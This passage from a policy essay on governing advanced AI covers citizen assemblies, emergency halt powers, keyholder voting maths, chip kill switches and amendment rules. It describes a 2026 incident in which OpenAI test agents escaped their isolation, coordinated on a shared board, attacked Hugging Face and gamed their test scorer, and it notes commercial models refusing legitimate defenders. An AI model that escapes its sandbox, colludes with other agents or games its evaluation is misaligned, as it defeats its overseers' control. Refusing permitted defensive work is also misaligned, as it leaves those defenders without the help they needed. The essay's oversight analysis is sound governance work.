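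Binding votes raise the hardest questions about legitimacy. One Project recommends *Open Democracy*, a book by the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that a lottery gives ordinary people an equal chance to hold power, which elections do not. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that everyone else would have to obey people they did not choose and cannot remove. Her objection is weaker if the assembly only sets the agenda, because the Council must still agree. One Project cites a poll in which 66 per cent of Americans supported citizen panels that would help set AI rules, but this does not show that people would obey a panel whose votes were binding.

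Governments could also interfere with a global assembly by choosing which of their citizens take part or punishing those who criticise them. The Chinese government might do this, and about 17 of every 100 randomly chosen members would live in China. Secret ballots would hide members' votes from their governments, but not what they said in the discussions.

One Project argues that an assembly can produce policy in weeks, but Ireland's assembly spent about five months on abortion, a subject most members already knew something about. A standing assembly could save the time spent recruiting members, and a panel drawn from it could advise the councils within days. Even such a panel would be too slow for a case like the power grid, where the Governance Council would have to apply priorities the public had already set.

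Assembly members would also depend on whoever briefed them, including developers with an interest in the outcome. Many members would probably ask a chatbot to explain the evidence, and one of the companies they were judging might well have made it. The charter could let critics and developers choose equal numbers of witnesses, and provide independent experts to answer questions during the sessions. It could also keep members' names secret until after the vote, which would make it harder for a company or its AI systems to target them. A small assembly is easier to protect than a worldwide online vote, but an attacker needs to influence far fewer people.

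Most of the public's influence should therefore come through agenda-setting. Binding votes would be safest where the public could only withhold permission for an irreversible step, since delay would leave existing protections in place. The statement against superintelligence that Susan Rice and Steve Bannon signed in 2025 makes "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting a prohibition, but does not define it. A charter could define it as a two-thirds vote in an assembly of 1,000 people chosen by lot, in addition to the approval of both councils.

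## Emergency powers, limits on the councils and amendment

A public assembly could keep a prohibition in place, but it would meet too slowly to stop a system that was already breaking into a power grid. Someone needs the power to act within hours in such an emergency. Article 6.1.4 of the 2024 framework would let the Governance Council intervene. Article 9.1 makes this a last resort that several keyholders must approve (a multi-signature rule), and forbids interventions that "violate or abuse the fundamental democratic rights" behind the constitution.

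Smitsman and colleagues do not list these rights. The condition could be read broadly enough to forbid every emergency order, because keyholders who act within an hour cannot consult the public. A narrower reading would let them stop a machine but not postpone an election to the council, close public records or punish critics. The main UN treaty on civil and political rights lets governments suspend some rights in a declared emergency but lists others they may never suspend, including freedom of thought and freedom from torture. Governments must also tell the other parties to the treaty what they have suspended and why. An AGI charter would need a similar list.

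### A sample clause

An emergency power needs a trigger, a standard of evidence, a decision-maker, a set of permitted actions, a time limit and a later review. The framework has two conflicting triggers and part of a rule on who decides. The clause below illustrates one way to supply the rest, and no government or author has proposed it.

> 1. *Trigger.* This power applies when an AI system, whether released or still under test, is causing or may soon cause many deaths, the failure of an essential service, or large-scale unauthorised entry into computer systems.
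> 2. *Evidence.* Any member state, operator or affected organisation may report a danger. A first order requires reasonable grounds for suspicion, stated in writing. An extension requires evidence tested by experts independent of the operator.
> 3. *Decision.* Any five of the nine keyholders may issue a first order. Only the Governance Council may extend it.
> 4. *Permitted action.* An order may require operators to search their logs, cut a system's network access or halt it. Operators must keep all logs and a complete copy of the system. No order may delete a system, authorise force or suspend a right listed in the annex.
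> 5. *Execution.* Each member state must ensure that operators on its territory obey within two hours, and give a named official the legal power to compel them.
> 6. *Duration.* A first order lapses after 72 hours. Extensions last up to 30 days each, and a halt may last no more than 90 days in total. After that, only the ordinary licensing procedure can keep the system off.
> 7. *Review.* An operator may challenge an order before three judges, who must rule within seven days. The keyholders must publish their reasons within 30 days, leaving out details that would help an attacker. An operator receives compensation from the charter's budget if the keyholders had no reasonable grounds.

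The clause requires better evidence for a longer halt because a longer halt does more harm. Suppose that halting the electricity trading system costs the company and its clients $3 million a day, that a blackout would cost $1 billion, and that the halt would certainly prevent it. A three-day halt costs $9 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a blackout is above 0.9 per cent. A 90-day halt costs $270 million and is worthwhile only if the chance is above 27 per cent. If the chance were 20 per cent, the council could justify a halt of up to 66 days. It would therefore be far too strict to allow the first order only on proof that the danger is "more likely than not".

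### Getting from an approval to a stopped machine

The duty to carry out the order is the easiest part to forget, especially in a design built on blockchain. Suppose five keyholders sign an order and a smart contract records that the trading system must stop. This only changes an entry in a database. The system runs on chips in a data centre in country A, and it will keep running until someone who controls the building or its computers shuts it down. Article 8.3 of the framework calls for smart contracts with automatic "emergency safeguards", but these would have the same limitation.

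Approval on a blockchain is enough to stop something only if that thing is also on the blockchain. In April 2026 a thief stole cryptocurrency worth $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO, and some of it was on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports that Arbitrum's Security Council froze about $71 million after the weekend of the theft. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council briefly replaced a program on Ethereum with a version that could freeze the funds, and then restored the original. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the money. The council could rewrite the software that determined who controlled the funds, so it did not need a court or police force to carry out the order. However, it froze only about a quarter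 of the stolen total. A council that halted one copy of an AI system would likewise be unable to control copies that had already reached other networks.

A charter could connect the keyholders to the machines by law, by contract or through hardware. Under the sample clause, each state passes a law that lets an official order a data centre to shut down. A contract could do the same if a company had to accept shutdown orders in return for a licence from the charter's agency. Scher and colleagues mention that new AI chips could contain locks that need regular approval from several countries, so the chips would stop working if those countries withheld it. With these locks, the keys would control machines directly, but a software fault or a stolen key could also switch off AI systems that hospitals depended on.

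A government might refuse to enforce an order. In that case, Scher and colleagues' draft allows any party to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone is building superintelligence or about to. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in urgent cases, sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council come first. The attacking state must publish its targets and the conditions on which it will stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change the regime. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

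These limits are better than none, but they depend heavily on the attacker's good faith. The Executive Council reviews an attack only afterwards, and if its review also needs consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The legal basis is also doubtful. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and few lawyers would call a training run an armed attack. The Charter takes precedence over other treaties, so the parties could not create a wider right to use force among themselves, let alone against a state that had never joined. A nuclear power would also be unlikely to accept the bombing of its data centres as treaty enforcement. The sample clause therefore excludes force, so it could not stop a determined government.

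### Nine keyholders

The number of signatures required determines how quickly the keyholders can act and how easily someone can misuse or obstruct the power. Suppose there are nine keyholders, and each can be reached within an hour with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance of reaching exactly k of them is C(9,k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁹⁻ᵏ, where C(9,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from nine. Summing these probabilities gives a 98 per cent chance of reaching at least five keyholders and a 74 per cent chance of reaching at least seven. If seven signatures were required, the keyholders would therefore be unable to act within an hour in about a quarter of emergencies, even if they all wanted to.

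It takes five refusals to block an order that needs five of nine signatures, but only three to block one that needs seven. Even one refusal cuts the chance of finding enough signatures within the hour from 98 to 94 per cent under the five-signature rule, and from 74 to 50 per cent under the seven-signature rule.

The stricter rule gives better protection against wrongful use. Suppose a company or government has a 10 per cent chance of bribing or threatening each keyholder successfully, again independently:

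| Signatures needed | Can act within an hour | Captured keyholders can force a halt | Captured keyholders can block a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | Over 99.99% | 61% | Almost never |
| 5 of 9 | 98% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| 7 of 9 | 74% | 0.0003% | 5.3% |

The first row matters for the data-centre kill switches in Forethought's joint AGI project. If each of the nine founders could use the switches alone, the project would be almost certain to stop in an emergency, but any one government could also stop it to win an unrelated dispute. Forethought accepts some of this risk because the switches are meant to prevent the United States from seizing the project.

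Five of nine is a good choice for a 72-hour halt, since a wrongful order would do limited damage. But it is optimistic to assume that each keyholder's availability is independent of the others'. If a cyberattack cut off three keyholders, the chance of reaching five of the remaining six would be 66 per cent, and a seven-signature rule would be impossible to satisfy. Keyholders should therefore live in different countries and have several ways to communicate, and no government should appoint more than one of them.

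Even after people respond, they need time to decide. Nine of the twelve members of Arbitrum's Security Council voted for the freeze after what one member called "countless hours" of technical, ethical and political debate, according to Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO*. AI keyholders would need to rehearse and to agree beforehand on what kind of evidence would justify a first order.

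### What an order could have done in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face is the best available test of such a power, because investigators have published a detailed timeline. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents turned an internal software server into a message board, used it to share ways of reaching the internet, and then attacked outside companies. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the board joined the attack, mostly to learn how to trick the program that scored their test.

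| Date | What happened | What an outside body could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | Asked questions, if OpenAI had a duty to report this |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after the server failed, then repaired it and resumed the tests | Kept the tests suspended until outsiders had read the logs |
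| 8 July | Agents rebuilt the message board and reached the internet again | Nothing, without live monitoring |
| 11–13 July | Agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems | Nothing against OpenAI, because nobody had linked the attack to it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which model was behind it | Ordered all developers to search their logs |
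| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and trace the attack to its own agents | Confirmed the halt and secured the evidence |

Eight days passed between the agents first running code on Hugging Face's servers and the alert at OpenAI. Keyholders who could act within an hour would have made little difference, because nobody knew whom to order to stop. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know whether the attacker was using a commercial model or one that anyone could download. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

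An order to search logs would have been the most useful measure at that point. Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which developers could have compared with traffic from their networks. If OpenAI had found a match on 17 July, it could have stopped the agents two days earlier. This would have been too late for Hugging Face, but the agents were still attacking OpenAI's systems. On 19 July they gained full control of one of its research clusters.

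Halting every powerful AI system until someone found the culprit would have been a mistake. Hugging Face had used language models to detect the intrusion, and it used them again to analyse the attack in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model it could run itself. A general halt might have shut down the defenders' AI while the agents kept working undetected inside OpenAI.

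The framework's tests might not have allowed any order. The agents copied a small amount of private data and put nobody's life in danger, so a lawyer could argue that they caused no severe harm and did not threaten critical infrastructure. The model that led the attack was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and it may not have counted as AGI. The sample clause therefore covers systems under test and large-scale break-ins.

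The best opportunities to act came before the attack, in late May and on 5 July, and taking them would have required ordinary supervision. The staff who handled the failed server in July did not know what the message board meant, although another team had seen it in use weeks before. If both teams had been required to report such behaviour to inspectors, the inspectors might have connected the two facts. Emergency powers work much better when someone already knows from routine reports what to look for.

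An international body would have mattered more if the attack had come from a rival country. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, says that the attack would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. The American government could not have ordered the company to stop, and might have thought the Chinese state was responsible. If both governments had joined a charter, the keyholders could have sent an order that China had already promised to enforce, and inspectors could have confirmed that the attack was an accident. This would probably have been the charter's most valuable contribution.

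### Power over every laboratory

A council that could stop any AI system in the world could abuse that power without building an AI of its own. If it halted some developers and spared others, it would decide who reached AGI first. If China is six to seven months behind, a 90-day halt of American laboratories alone would close almost half the gap. The council could also call a system dangerous because dissidents used it, or because it competed with a company that a powerful member wanted to protect.

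Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their plan could serve an authoritarian government, since it puts AI chips in a few known places and tracks researchers, but they argue that the current course is worse. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Their agreement would prevent this and give societies time to build better institutions.

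Their argument is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its builders could control it. Someone who expects neither would see a new surveillance system guarding against a danger that might never come. Even if the alternative is worse, the council could become oppressive, so the charter needs limits on it.

The 2024 framework calls for democratic representation and transparency in the councils, but it gives no court the power to enforce them. It mentions a possible "Constitutional Court" that would examine AI applications whose effects passed certain thresholds of harm, but it does not give that court authority to overrule the Governance Council.

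A court with that authority could protect people from arbitrary orders, though perhaps slowly. In 2001 the UN Security Council froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on suspicion of financing terrorism, without a hearing before an independent judge. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the EU measure that applied the freeze, but the Security Council's committee did not remove him from its list until 2012. An AI company would be out of business well before the end of a wait that long, so the sample clause gives judges seven days. They might still defer to secret evidence they could not test, or wrongly allow a dangerous system to restart. Biometric Update notes that the American order against two Anthropic models in June 2026, which followed reports of a way around their safeguards, raised similar questions about evidence and review.

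An emergency order with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it, but governments get used to renewing emergency powers. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks of November 2015, at first for 12 days. Parliament kept extending it until November 2017, and by then had written some of the powers into ordinary law. South Africa's constitution makes repeated extensions harder by letting parliament extend an emergency once by a simple majority but requiring 60 per cent for every further extension. An AGI charter could copy this rule, and also bar the council from evading the 90-day limit by issuing a new order on the same evidence.

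Council members or keyholders might also abuse their positions, so the charter could let those who appointed them recall them. But a powerful state could use recall to punish officials for acting independently. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, the head of the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful, but his successor was already in office. Recall should therefore require proof of misconduct before an independent panel.

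Separating powers would make it harder for one group to control every step. The inspectors would hold the evidence, the keyholders could issue only short-term orders, the council could only extend those orders, and judges could lift them. The separation would fail if the same few governments chose all four groups, or if all four relied on one company's account of the facts. It would also fail if each group waited for another to act and none did.

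The last protection is the right to leave. Most arms control treaties let a state withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice. Scher and colleagues' draft requires 12 months' notice. During that time, the departing state must hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making machines, or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also suggest that China and the United States could install kill switches in each other's data centres.

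Easy withdrawal would let a state leave as soon as cheating became attractive, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue nuclear weapons. But if a state must give up its AI infrastructure to leave, it can't use the threat of departure to restrain an abusive council. A charter could apply the 12-month procedure to a state that simply changed its mind, but let a departing state keep its chips if a court found that it had suffered serious abuse. A smaller group of states it trusted would then inspect the chips. This exception would work only if the court was still independent.

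### Changing the charter

Leaving would be less tempting if members could correct the charter's mistakes. Existing treaties and proposals differ mainly in who can block a change:

| Text | Who must agree to a change | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter | Two-thirds of the General Assembly, then ratification by two-thirds of members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | Each permanent member |
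| Technical annexes of the Chemical Weapons Convention | Nobody objects within 90 days of the council's recommendation, or the full conference approves | Nobody |
| MIRI draft, main text | Consensus of the Executive Council | The United States or China |
| Forethought's draft treaty | Two-thirds of votes, weighted by investment | The United States |

The UN Charter's rule would require 129 of today's 193 members. Members have amended the Charter only three times, most recently in 1973. Political pressure can sometimes overcome permanent members' reluctance. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Security Council from 11 members to 15. Only one of the five permanent members voted in favour, but all five later ratified the change because newly independent countries were demanding seats and refusing would have been politically damaging. Ratification still took 20 months.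 If training efficiency tripled every year, the computation needed for a dangerous capability would fall to about a sixth of its original level in that time.

Amending the MIRI draft is much faster because only two governments need to agree. They must explain a proposed amendment to the other parties, who can make suggestions but have no vote. A country could therefore join an agreement to monitor 16 chips and later be required to surrender them all. Many governments would see this as a reason not to join.

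A better way to gain speed is to put technical details in annexes that members can change without ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this, though its members can still be slow. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the convention's list of controlled chemicals. Members did not agree to add this class of poison until November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. An AI annex would need shorter deadlines. It should contain only lists and methods, such as what a company must record during a test, and not rules on who may order a halt or for how long. Otherwise the council could widen its own powers by calling the change technical.

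Regular reviews let members notice problems before a crisis. Scher and colleagues would hold a conference of all parties every three years, and suggest that even this may be too infrequent. But a planned conference may never meet, or may meet without changing anything. The UN Charter put a review conference on the General Assembly's agenda for 1955, and it has never taken place. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members meet every five years but have never amended the treaty, and their 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed document.

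Forethought would put more pressure on every member to negotiate by making its whole treaty temporary. Permanent arrangements would have to replace it within five years of the first AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat, on which the proposal is modeled, also began with interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them in 1973. Forethought does not specify what happens if members miss the deadline. If the treaty lapsed, its safeguards would disappear when the systems were most powerful, but if it continued, the United States would have little reason to give up its majority.

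Smitsman and colleagues' "singularity protocol", which allows for changes to the constitution itself, raises the hardest version of this problem. An amendment that took 20 months could arrive after several generations of new systems, but one that took a week would make it easier to seize control during the confusion. Several national constitutions guard against this danger by forbidding amendments during an emergency. Brazil's, for example, cannot be amended under a state of siege. An AGI charter with such a rule could be stuck with outdated provisions if the singularity itself was the emergency.

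Temporary amendments would let the Governance Council change a technical rule at once by a large majority, but the change would lapse after six months unless members ratified it. No temporary amendment could extend anyone's term, weaken the court, lengthen an emergency order or alter the amendment procedure. The council would also have to disclose which AI systems had helped to draft or analyse the change. After a singularity, the people voting would probably depend on AI to understand an amendment, and the systems advising them might be the ones the amendment was meant to restrain.
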